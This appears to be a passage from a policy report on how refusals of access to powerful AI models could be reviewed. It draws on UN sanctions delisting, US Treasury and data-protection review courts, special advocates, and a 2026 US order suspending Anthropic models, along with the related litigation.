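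The British arrangement sensibly has the FCA write the rules and decide on applications, while the tribunal checks its facts and reasoning. For AI, a regulator could write the criteria, the company could apply them, and a small tribunal with security expertise could hear appeals about the most dangerous tiers. The tribunal would send cases back to the company rather than grant access itself. To stop the company from repeatedly refusing the same applicant on new grounds, the tribunal should require it to state all its grounds the first time and let it add more only when it finds new evidence.

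### Who is liable for a false grant

Suppose an ombudsman orders an AI company to give a tester access to a model, and the tester uses it to break into a hospital's computer systems. The tester is liable, but may be abroad or have no money. The company will say that it opposed giving access and had no choice. The hospital also couldn't claim damages from the ombudsman for a decision made in good faith, if the ombudsman had the protection that the Financial Services and Markets Act gives Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service. Reviewers need this protection because they would hardly ever rule for a refused user without it, but it could leave the hospital with nobody to claim from.

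The law or contract that creates the ombudsman should settle in advance who is liable if access granted under its order leads to harm. The company should not be liable merely for obeying the order. It should remain responsible for what happens after it grants access, since it can monitor the tester's use and cut off access if an attack begins. The order must therefore leave the company free to suspend the user over later conduct. Part of the industry levy could go into a fund for people harmed by access that a reviewer ordered.

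When a tribunal sends a case back, the company makes the new decision and stays responsible for it. The company therefore has good reason to check the applicant again, and it can set conditions that a judge might not think of, such as a supervised trial. This is another reason to prefer sending a case back when it involves a tool that can attack power grids.

Longpre and colleagues place responsibility for misuse on the organisation that approved the user. A large university could insure itself and discipline a staff member who misused a model. A charity with five employees couldn't pay for a hospital's losses, so it would either stay out of the scheme or approve only people it already knew. Limiting liability to cases where the organisation skipped the checks it had promised would let smaller organisations take part. The rest of the risk would fall on the AI company, which earns money from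 the access and can switch it off.

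## Reviewing a refusal that rests on secret evidence

HSBC closed Mr G's account, and he lost his case at the Financial Ombudsman Service without seeing the evidence behind the decision. Like the shopkeeper who sold a van for cash, he may have had an innocent explanation and not known that anyone needed it.

Secret evidence is evidence that a decision relies on but that the refused user is not allowed to see. An AI company may need to protect its detection methods and its sources. For example, a warning may have come from someone inside the applicant's firm whom the firm could easily identify. A government's warning may come from intercepted messages.

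The United Nations and the US government have both had to set up a way to review cases that involve secret evidence. The UN has an Ombudsperson for people on its terrorism sanctions list, and the US has a special court for Europeans who think American intelligence agencies have misused their data.

### The Kadi judgments

In October 2001 the UN Security Council's sanctions committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of Al-Qaida. Every country had to freeze his assets and refuse him entry. He had no way to ask the UN to reconsider. *Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions* (Biersteker and van den Herik, 2026) quotes a senior UN official as saying "no one thought about individual rights to due process at the outset".

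From 2002 a listed person could ask their own government to take up the case with the government that had proposed the listing. This was useless to anyone whose government didn't want to help. From 2006 listed people could write to the Focal Point, a UN office that passed requests to the committee without judging them.

Kadi sued in Europe, where the EU had turned the UN listing into EU law. He lost in 2005 but won on appeal in 2008, because the EU had frozen his money without telling him the evidence against him. The EU then gave him a summary of the reasons and listed him again. He challenged the new listing, and the EU's highest court ruled for him in 2013.

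The 2013 judgment set out how a court should handle secret evidence. The authority must prove at least one of its reasons. It can ask the court to keep evidence from the person, but the court decides whether the secrecy is justified and how far to trust evidence that the person couldn't answer. If the authority won't show the evidence even to the court, the court must decide the case without it.

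According to Biersteker and van den Herik, the early judgments raised fears that European countries would stop carrying out UN sanctions if their highest court ordered them to, and that other countries would follow. The Security Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson in December 2009. Kadi came off the list in 2012, after 11 years, on the Ombudsperson's recommendation.

### How the UN Ombudsperson handles a request

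The Ombudsperson serves people and organisations on the list for ISIL (also called Islamic State) and Al-Qaida. The committee that controls the list has 15 members, one for each country on the Security Council. The case of Yassine Chekkouri, whose dates appear in the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024), went through four stages:

1. Gathering information. The office sent Chekkouri's petition to the committee on 23 June 2023. It then had six months to ask governments what they knew about him. A case that began in March 2025 had a limit of four months.
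2. Dialogue. The Ombudsperson discusses the case with the petitioner, usually in an interview in the petitioner's own country, and writes a report recommending that the committee keep or remove the name. The committee received the report on Chekkouri on 23 April 2024.
3. Decision. The Ombudsperson presented the report on 21 June, and the committee removed Chekkouri's name on 23 August.
4. Notification. On 6 September the office sent Chekkouri a formal notice and a copy of the report with the sensitive parts blacked out.

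The UN Ombudsperson for the ISIL and Al-Qaida sanctions list considers whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for a person's listing today, not whether the sanctions committee was right to list them originally. A petitioner can therefore get off the list by showing that they have changed their life, and a government can accept the result without admitting a mistake. An AI company's staff might also find it easier to reverse a refusal if the reviewer considered only whether it is justified now.

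Once the petitioner has given an account, the Ombudsperson expects governments that want to keep the listing to respond with more than the published summary of reasons, or at least to explain why that summary still holds. If a national court has ruled against the petitioner, the Ombudsperson examines the information behind the verdict rather than treating the verdict as decisive, because the court may have been answering a different question.

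Since 2011, when the Ombudsperson recommends delisting, the name comes off after a fixed period unless all 15 committee members want to keep it or the chair refers the case to the Security Council at a member's request. The government that proposed the listing therefore can't block its removal alone, as it could under a rule of consensus. It has to persuade the other 14 members or take the case to the Council. The Insurance Commission of The Bahamas sets out the delisting rule in a notice to local firms.

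The committee has never voted down a recommendation to delist. Biersteker and van den Herik therefore call the procedure an effective remedy in practice but not in law, because the Security Council has the final say. A recommendation to keep a name on the list is final immediately, and the committee usually confirms it on the day it hears the report.

### How many people have got off the list

By March 2025 the committee had decided 105 requests that went through the whole procedure. It granted 72 (69%) and refused 33, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025).

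Petitioners' success rate has fallen over time. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2019) reported 57 successes in the first 74 cases, or 77%. Petitioners won 15 of the next 31 cases, or 48%. Perhaps the people with the strongest cases applied early, including some whom governments had hurriedly listed after the September 2001 attacks. With so few cases, chance may also explain some of the fall.

Even the lower rate is much higher than the 3% of appeals that Anthropic granted in the second half of 2025, though the two aren't comparable as measures of error, because Anthropic's appellants include anyone who filled in a form. The UN's figures show that when someone independent examined secret evidence that 15 governments had once accepted, the evidence was often too weak or too old to justify the listing.

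Few people apply to the Ombudsperson's office, which accepted only 112 petitions in its first 15 years and none between late March and late September 2024. The Ombudsperson at the time, the former Malaysian judge Richard Malanjum, thought that many listed people didn't know the office existed.

The procedure may also have kept disputes out of court. Biersteker and van den Herik counted 13 legal challenges to UN listings that ended between 2017 and 2023. All came from people on other UN sanctions lists, who can't use the Ombudsperson. The ISIL and Al-Qaida list includes about 39% of the people and organisations under UN sanctions, so one might have expected about five challenges from it. Some courts now decline to hear a case until the person has applied to the Ombudsperson.

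People on the other lists still have to use the Focal Point. The Security Council voted in July 2024 to let the Focal Point gather information and talk to petitioners, much as the Ombudsperson does, but it can't make a recommendation. Biersteker and van den Herik worry that this weaker version will become the norm, because it covers 14 sanctions programmes and the Ombudsperson covers one.

### What the Ombudsperson can't see or control

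The Ombudsperson depends on governments for information. By March 2025 the office had 22 standing arrangements for seeing classified information and one ad hoc arrangement. These help because they settle in advance what a government will share and what the report may reveal, so the office doesn't have to negotiate those terms against a deadline. But no government has to share anything. In the two cases that finished between March and September 2024, seven governments did not reply. Some governments will discuss sensitive material only in person.

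This weakness can help the petitioner, since a government that stays silent gives the Ombudsperson no reason to keep the listing. But the Ombudsperson might also recommend delisting a dangerous person because the only government with good evidence didn't trust the office with it. The success rate can't show how often that has happened.

Until June 2024, petitioners got a summary of the information in their case. Now they get the redacted report whether they win or lose, but only after the decision, so it is mainly useful for a second attempt. Malanjum also complained that the published reasons for a listing often stay the same even after the Ombudsperson has examined them. A person who tries again may therefore be answering allegations that the Ombudsperson had already discounted in the last report.

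The office is less independent than its record suggests. The Ombudsperson works on a consultant's contract that depends on approval of the UN's budget, and by 2025 the UN could no longer guarantee the money for extended periods. In one case the office had to cancel an interview with a petitioner because it had no travel funds. The interview went ahead after the committee allowed two extra months. Translation delays have held up other cases. Malanjum wrote that measures by the UN's administration had not solved the office's underlying lack of autonomy. He resigned in March 2025, effective that October.

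Security Council members didn't agree on who should chair the Council's committees until late May 2025, and in 2026 they had still not agreed by July, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Chairs manage delisting requests, among other things, and without them the Council's monthly presidents have done only the most urgent work. The committee still decided two delisting cases in February and March 2025, but the fixed period protects a petitioner only once the committee has taken up the report.

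### Asking the US Treasury to remove a name

The US runs its own sanctions lists through the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). A listed person who wants to be removed writes to OFAC, the same office that listed them. They can argue that the evidence was insufficient or that circumstances have changed, and can offer to take steps such as resigning from a company. They can also ask for a meeting, which OFAC may refuse. OFAC sends a written decision, but its rules set no deadline, and no independent reviewer reads the file before OFAC decides.

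Someone who loses can sue, but the court will normally ask only whether OFAC's decision was reasonable given the record, and the government can show the judge classified evidence that the person and their lawyer never see. In 2012 a federal appeals court found that OFAC had treated an Oregon charity, Al Haramain, unfairly. The court said OFAC should have given the charity its reasons promptly and tried to reduce the harm done by secrecy, for example by providing an unclassified summary or letting a security-cleared lawyer read the evidence. But the charity stayed on the list, because the judges thought fuller disclosure would not have changed the result.

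OFAC's control over its own list also makes it easy to remove a name for reasons unconnected with the evidence. Human Rights First's *U.S. Global Magnitsky and Related Sanctions End of Year Update* (2026), which covers sanctions for corruption and human-rights abuse, found that in 2025 the administration removed a former president of Paraguay, a Hungarian minister and a Brazilian judge from the list without giving Congress the notice the law requires. Human Rights First thought the judge should never have been listed. The missing notices left outsiders with less chance to question the removals, though they don't prove that any of the three was wrong.

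A user who is refused access to an AI model and can appeal only to the company that refused them is in much the same position as someone petitioning the US Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) to be removed from its sanctions list. The UN's procedure is slower and poorer, but a petitioner there at least knows that someone other than the accuser will read the file.

### The Data Protection Review Court

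The US created the Data Protection Review Court in October 2022 to persuade the EU that Europeans' personal data would be safe with American companies. A European who suspects that a US intelligence agency has handled their data unlawfully complains through their national data-protection authority. They don't have to show that any agency has collected the data, which would usually be impossible. An official in the office of the Director of National Intelligence investigates first, and the complainant can then ask the court to review the result.

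Despite its name, the Data Protection Review Court is part of the Justice Department, not the ordinary judiciary. The attorney general appoints its judges for renewable four-year terms and can remove them only for causes such as misconduct or incapacity. The judges come from outside the government and hold security clearances. The first eight, appointed in 2023, included former attorney general Eric Holder. Three judges hear each case. They can read the classified record and request more information, and the intelligence agencies must obey their decision.

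For every case, the judges choose a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who sees the secret evidence and argues the complainant's side without disclosing it to them. The special advocate is not the complainant's own lawyer and owes them no duty of confidence. The advocate can send the complainant written questions, but officials first check that the questions don't reveal anything secret.

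At the end, the complainant gets a standard reply saying that the review either found no violation or led to an order to correct one. The reply doesn't reveal which, or whether any agency collected the person's data. Someone whose emails an agency had read illegally would get the same reply as someone whose data no agency had collected.

Complainants therefore can't tell from the reply whether the court works. It is unclear how many cases the court has decided, and a count without the results wouldn't help much. The UN Ombudsperson keeps the losing petitioners' names and all the reports confidential but still publishes how many people won.

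Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to strike down the data-transfer agreement that relies on this arrangement. One of his arguments was that the review court was not independent of the US government. The General Court rejected the challenge on 3 September 2025, and Latombe appealed to the EU's highest court, as Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg* records.

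The General Court gave weight to the limits on removing judges from the US Data Protection Review Court and to the ban on officials interfering with their work. But it assessed these safeguards as they stood in July 2023, when the European Commission approved the arrangement. In January 2025, President Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a watchdog that the attorney general is supposed to consult about the judges. The ruling does not settle whether the US court is still as independent as it appeared in 2023.

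### How much a special advocate can do

Britain has used special advocates since 1997, when Parliament introduced them for deportation cases involving national security. The advocate can talk freely to the person before reading the secret evidence, but afterwards normally needs the court's permission. An advocate who reads that the person met a terrorist in Leeds on 4 May might have no way to ask where the person was that day.

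In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, set a minimum for disclosure in *AF (No 3)*, a case about suspects whom the government had placed under strict curfews based on secret evidence. The judges held that a suspect must learn enough about the allegations to give the special advocate useful instructions, even if the sources and details stay secret. A special advocate makes up for some of what the person can't see, but can't do much for someone who doesn't know what the accusation is.

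The Data Protection Review Court doesn't guarantee that minimum. The UN Ombudsperson can discuss the allegations with the petitioner but provides no advocate who has read the secret material. Offering both the discussion and such an advocate would be better than offering either alone.

| | UN Ombudsperson | US Treasury delisting | Data Protection Review Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the affected person learns | A published summary of the reasons; questions during the dialogue; a redacted report after the decision | The public reasons, sometimes with an unclassified summary | The same reply whether they win or lose |
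| What the reviewer sees | Whatever governments choose to share | OFAC sees its own file; a judge can read the classified part if the person sues | The agencies' record, including classified material |
| Who argues for the person | The person or their lawyer, without the secret evidence | The person or their lawyer, without the secret evidence | A special advocate who has seen it |
| Who can override the result | All 15 committee members together, or the Security Council | OFAC decides for itself; a court can overturn an unreasonable decision | No agency, though a president could abolish the court |

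### Letting an intermediary test the evidence

Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that people need more than an explanation to challenge a decision made by software. For example, a person who learns that their risk score was 0.73 can't tell from that whether the score was right. Stewart collected 168 legal disputes about such decisions. Of the disputes that had ended, people won 101 of the 109 in which they had obtained at least some of the evidence, and 1 of the 11 in which they had obtained none.

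The gap probably exaggerates the value of evidence, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure in cases that already look strong. Only 11 finished cases lacked evidence, and one researcher classified all 168. The figures are still a reason to doubt that better-written refusal notices can fix a process in which nobody on the user's side can check the facts.

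For most decisions, Stewart would let people test the software themselves. They could change one detail of their application, submit it again in a test version and see whether the result changed, up to 50 times. That would be reckless for software that looks for attackers, who could use it to find out which details give them away. For fraud, abuse and national security, Stewart proposes going through an intermediary, with several variants:

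- Licensed representatives would examine the system for the affected person and report what mattered in plain terms. They would work under professional secrecy and face punishment for misusing what they learned.
- Escrow would place the results with a neutral third party, who would check how the system behaved without revealing how it works. Stewart suggests this for national security, with a judge examining the material in private.
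- Delayed disclosure would release information once attackers could no longer exploit it. Stewart's example is 48 to 72 hours for decisions about online posts.
- Regulators could run their own tests, and gatekeepers could publish error rates for different groups of people.

Nobody has tried this package, and Stewart concedes that the institutions to run it don't yet exist. The delay is the hardest part to apply to AI access. A method for linking a new account to a banned one may need to stay secret for years, and a security tester can't wait that long. Delay works better when the need for secrecy ends with a particular event, such as the close of an investigation.

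Unlike a special advocate, a licensed representative can report findings back to the user. This makes the representative more useful to the user but increases the risk of a leak. A representative who handles 50 refusals will learn a lot about how a company detects attackers, even if each summary is harmless. A company could reduce this risk by using a small number of representatives and reading their summaries before users receive them, provided that the reviewer settles any dispute about what to remove.

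### A firm refused because its access might leak

Anthropic can turn down an organisation if there is a high risk that the capabilities will leak or that someone will force it to hand over access. Suppose an invented firm, Halden Grid, tests the controls of power stations and applies to an AI company for a tier that allows attacks on them. The company refuses because of the risk of diversion. Its file contains three pieces of evidence:

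- A law in Halden's country lets the security service demand passwords from any business.
- The company's software has matched an employee's laptop to an account it banned for theft.
- A friendly government has warned the company that one of Halden's shareholders is a front for a foreign military supplier.

The law is public, so the company should cite it openly. Halden could then offer to restrict access to an office abroad, so that nobody in its home country could sign in. The reviewer might not think this enough, but both sides could argue about it without secrecy. If the company labelled the whole file secret because part of it was, Halden could not give its best answer.

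The company can tell Halden about the link between a member of staff and a banned account, but not about the laptop. An advocate who has read the file could ask Halden for the purchase records of all its equipment, along with several irrelevant documents, so that Halden doesn't learn which of its 40 laptops is at issue. If the records show that Halden bought the laptop second-hand in June, after the theft in March, the link means very little.

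The warning about the shareholder is harder to handle. If only four people know about the shareholding, even a mention of ownership could expose the source. The advocate could still ask for a list of everyone who has owned part of Halden in the past five years, a request any applicant to such a tier might expect. A licensed representative could also run Halden's application through the company's screening with and without that shareholder. If the result doesn't change, the company can drop the warning from the case.

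If the list shows that the shareholder sold all its shares last spring, the reviewer can ask the government whether it knows of any remaining connection. The test, as with the UN Ombudsperson, is whether there is a risk now, so a firm with a shareholder who did pose a risk could solve the problem by buying the shares back.

If the government refuses to show its evidence to the company, the advocate or the reviewer, a court would have to ignore that evidence under the 2013 Kadi judgment. That rule is right for banning an existing user, where the company should have to prove misconduct, but it is risky for a tool that can attack power stations, because ignoring a true warning could be disastrous. A new applicant has to show that it is safe, so the reviewer could refuse Halden because its ownership remains unclear. The reviewer should not record that Halden is a front, because nobody in the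 review has seen proof of that.

### What a company without cleared lawyers could copy

Most of an AI company's secret evidence, such as its detection methods and its informants' names, is unclassified and belongs to the company, which can show it to anyone it trusts. The company needs lawyers with security clearances only for material that a government supplied on that condition. For everything else, it could keep a short list of outside lawyers and former security testers, bind them to secrecy by contract and pay them a fixed retainer whoever wins. The refused user could choose one from the list.

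Such an advocate is needed only when the secret evidence would decide the result, so the reviewer should first ask whether the refusal would stand on the open evidence alone. If Marlow Testing can be refused because it lacks a second certified tester, nobody needs to argue about a secret tip as well.

The advocate should talk to the user before opening the file, as British advocates do, and should be able to ask the user questions afterwards. The company's security staff can check each question for leaks. If they object to one, the reviewer should decide, because staff who dislike the appeal could otherwise block every useful question. The user should also learn the substance of the accusation, as in *AF (No 3)*. For example, the company could say, "We believe that someone outside your firm has used your account." An honest firm could then investigate without learning how the company knows.

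The UN's redacted report is worth copying too, but the user should get a draft before the decision, while corrections can still affect it. The company should record what it removed and why, so that the reviewer can check that it didn't remove facts merely because they were embarrassing.

Escrow can be simple. When the company refuses someone on secret grounds, it could deposit a sealed copy of the evidence with an outside law firm the same day. On appeal, the reviewer would open the copy and know that the company hadn't added better reasons since. The company could also set a time to reconsider the secrecy, such as when an investigation ends or a detection method is retired. If the evidence no longer needs to be secret by then, the user would get the reasons, which may help with their next application.

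A company could also adopt the UN's rule that a recommendation takes effect unless somebody stops it. If the reviewer recommended restoring an ordinary account, the company would restore it unless a named senior executive objected in writing within, say, five working days. This is much safer than restoring an account when the company misses a deadline for sending its file, because a reviewer has already examined the evidence. For attack tools, access should require the executive's explicit approval, but the executive should still give reasons for rejecting a recommendation.

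The Data Protection Review Court's standard reply, which hides the result of a review from the complainant, would be of little use in appeals over AI access, because a refused user could find out the result by trying to sign in. That secrecy is possible in surveillance cases because an order to delete intercepted emails changes nothing that the complainant can see.

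## When a government orders or makes the refusal

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, and Anthropic cut off everyone's access to both. Customers had no obvious way to appeal, because Anthropic could not overrule the government and the government had written only to Anthropic.

### Executive Order 14409

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of new models. A developer can ask the government whether an unreleased model is a "covered frontier model", one with advanced cyber capabilities. If it is, the developer can give officials access to it for up to 30 days before other partners get it, and then work with the officials to choose those partners. The order explicitly creates no requirement for a licence or permit before release.

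The law firm Wilson Sonsini pointed out that a developer would find it hard to dispute the government's conclusions. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide whether a model is covered. Officials share the results with the developer only "as appropriate" and have no deadline for replying. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* was more reassuring, stressing that the government has no veto and the developer still decides when to release its model. WilmerHale represents Anthropic in its litigation against the Pentagon, but its description of the order was accurate on this point. A developer could decline the review, but would struggle to contest the result if it took part.

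### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent his letter three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes the order to suspend access for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", which included Anthropic's own foreign staff. A customer's lawsuit later alleged that the company had about 90 minutes to comply or face civil and criminal penalties, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

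The government did not publicly explain its concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and considered the weakness narrow and its effects minor. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, read an analysis of the research by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider. He told reporters he had found no risk that other public models didn't also pose.

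On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of American organisations. Lutnick wrote that the company's work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress". Fable 5 remained unavailable, although it had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

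OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers on 26 June in response to an informal government request, not a published order. O'Brien reported that OpenAI said the model did not cross the company's threshold for serious risk, and that this kind of government process should not become "the long-term default". Other customers waited about two weeks for access.

### Defenders and allies on the outside

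Two days after Lutnick's letter, 54 security professionals asked him and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the ban. Poireault (2026) summarises their argument in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*. They accepted that Anthropic's models were good at finding and exploiting flaws, but said that other models, including Chinese ones, could do much the same. They argued that the ban therefore deprived defenders of a tool while attackers could still use similar ones. They also wanted future assessments to follow an open, scientific process. More than a hundred people had signed by 16 June.

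The timing of the suspension made the loss of access worse. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that companies were using their early access to prepare before attackers caught up (*Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). She added that a broad ban on foreigners also splits security teams with members of several nationalities.

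Allied governments had no more warning than anyone else. Britain's AI Security Institute was testing the models when it lost access. The EU had negotiated for weeks to get Mythos and lost it within days of Anthropic's offer. Mythos 5 became available again on 26 June, but only to American organisations. Chatham House argued that shutting out allied safety institutes weakens the evidence that the US itself relies on. RUSI contrasted the classified American test with EU law, which publicly sets out the AI Office's powers to demand access to a model. It also asked what recourse there was for people "placed on the wrong side of the line".

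The government's best defence is that it could not wait. If criminals can get around a model's safeguards, holding a hearing first gives them more time to do it. That justifies a short suspension before anyone has been heard, but not sorting users by nationality, since an American criminal could exploit the same weakness as a foreign one and a Canadian programmer might have no interest in doing so.

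### Asking the Commerce Department to think again

Lutnick had sent what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. The Commerce Department fairly often sends these letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular buyers in China, and does not publish them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* found the method familiar but called this letter's breadth unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

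A company facing a licence requirement can apply for a licence. If officials intend to refuse, the export rules require them to tell the applicant why and allow 20 days for a reply. This process works for a chip maker with one disputed buyer, but Anthropic would have needed permission for users in almost every country.

The other route was an administrative appeal under Part 756 of the export rules (15 CFR Part 756). Anyone "directly and adversely affected" by an action of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs export controls, has 45 days to appeal to the under secretary who heads it. Some actions are excluded, such as issuing a regulation, but an "is informed" letter probably qualifies. The under secretary must give a written decision with reasons. In other respects the appeal is weak:

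- The under secretary has to decide only "within a reasonable time".
- The person appealing has no right to a hearing.
- The order stays in force during the appeal unless the under secretary agrees to suspend it.
- The under secretary's decision is final within the department.

A more basic problem in June was that the under secretary works for the secretary of commerce, who had signed the letter. Anthropic would have been asking an official to overrule their own boss. The law forbids US bank supervisors to arrange their appeals this way.

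Part 756 does not limit appeals to the company that received the letter, so customers could have argued that the order directly affected them too. But the order would have been hard to appeal without seeing the letter, and customers could read it only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Fable 5 returned before the 45-day period for filing an appeal had ended.

### What a court can still consider

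People who think a federal agency has treated them unlawfully normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge overturn a decision that is unreasonable, badly explained or contrary to law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control decisions from this kind of review (50 U.S.C. 4821). People can still challenge those decisions in court, but only by claiming that the government violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave it.

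Courts make the second kind difficult to win. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, sued after the Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist over alleged forced labour. The company argued that the 2018 Act did not allow blacklisting for human-rights reasons. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the listing. The company had to show that the department had broken a clear and mandatory limit, not just offer a better reading of the Act.

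This would have mattered a great deal in a challenge to Lutnick's letter, because the main objection to the letter is about the meaning of "export". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US can count as exporting it to their home country, but only if the company "releases" it. Someone who uses Fable 5 types a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

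The government could reply that access may amount to releasing the technology slowly, because a foreign laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the replies. Anthropic itself has complained of this method, called distillation. According to the essay, the government's argument would probably fail, because people can also work backwards from finished software to its source code, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner finished software as a release.

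A judge deciding the question afresh might well agree with the essay, but under the *Changji Esquel* test, the government could win with the weaker argument as long as no rule plainly forbade what it did. The Commerce Department relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. The challengers may do better with the narrower point that this rule does not obviously cover a programmer in Toronto. But the department also cited a much broader power to place interim controls on emerging technology.

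### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion's product depended on Anthropic's models and that some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. Legion described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime.

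Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which a separate law on economic emergencies stops the president from restricting. That argument has a weakness, because the Commerce Department based its letter on export-control law, which has no identical protection.

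The department lifted the order a week after Legion sued. No ruling on Legion's arguments had been reported by early December. Courts usually dismiss a challenge to an order that no longer exists, unless the government seems likely to repeat it. Legion got what it had asked for, but it did not recover the work it lost during those nineteen days. The government can therefore cut customers off for a few weeks and withdraw the order before a judge decides whether it was legal.

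### Who can sue

The developer is in the best position to bring a case. Anthropic had the letter, the technical evidence and the money for lawyers, and the order was addressed to it, but it chose to negotiate. While Legion was suing, Anthropic said it was "grateful to the administration" for working with it to resolve the matter. Negotiating may have been the quickest way to get the models back, but it left customers dependent on a company that, like other AI companies, needs officials' goodwill for its next release.

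A customer has to show that the government's action caused its loss and that a ruling would help. Legion had a good case because its Canadian developers were in the group the order named. An American firm with only American staff would have had a weaker case, since the order didn't bar it from using Fable 5. Such a firm lost access because Anthropic couldn't tell its users' nationalities apart. The firm could reply that this was the predictable result of giving Anthropic 90 minutes to check every customer's nationality.

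Foreign customers have fewer arguments. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no free-speech rights under the US Constitution, so a hospital in Lyon could probably argue only that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers.

A company left off the list for GPT-5.6 would have had the greatest difficulty appealing, because there was no published order to challenge and the company could not know who had left it off. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people whose social media posts had been removed or demoted claimed that officials had pressured the platforms. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because they could not show that the platforms had acted on that pressure rather than on their own judgement. An AI company that refuses a customer because of an official's objection should therefore tell the customer so, because otherwise neither the company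 nor the government has to answer for the decision.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Anthropic did sue the government over another matter, and that case is the best recent evidence of how far judges defer to the government on national security. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In early March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered its products removed from military systems within 180 days and restricted contractors' use of them. In this dispute the government was refusing to use a model, whereas in June it stopped other people from using one, but both cases depend on whether a court will question officials who cite national security.

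The Pentagon used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge its use of each in a different court. Anthropic won in California in August and lost in Washington in September.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The memo relied on the claim that Anthropic had a secret way into its models once the military was using them, which the government later backed away from. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody fully understands. The remaining reason was that officials did not trust a company that had criticised them in the press.

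The government's behaviour made this harder to believe. Days before the designation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to force Anthropic to supply Claude, arguing that it was essential to national security. Just after the designation, the Pentagon told the company that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin concluded that invoking national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

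The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority thought that Anthropic could affect how Claude worked by training each new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using an old version forever. It considered Anthropic's good intentions irrelevant because the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

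| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a supply-chain risk | Anthropic did not fit the definition | A company that can limit what its product does may be a risk, whatever its motive |
| Lack of advance notice | Unlawful, because the Pentagon had shown no urgency | Harmless, because Anthropic could respond afterwards |
| Anthropic's criticism of the government | The reason for the penalty, which made it unlawful retaliation | Protected speech, but the reason for the exclusion was the refused contract term |
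| Result | The court set the designation aside | The designation stays in force |

The two laws define risk differently, which explains part of the disagreement. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But Anthropic lost under the law that, as written, gives companies more protection. According to Lawfare, that law gives a company 30 days' notice, a chance to respond and review in the D.C. Circuit, while the law in the California case operates entirely within the Pentagon. Officials claimed urgency, skipped the notice period and let Anthropic respond only afterwards. Hegseth rejected the company's arguments on 3 June, three months after his original decision.

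If a court took the same approach to access decisions, the government could cut off a security firm and not hear its objections until months later. The firm would also struggle to get its access back while it waited. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's needs during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had presented evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so a small testing firm's losses would count for even less.

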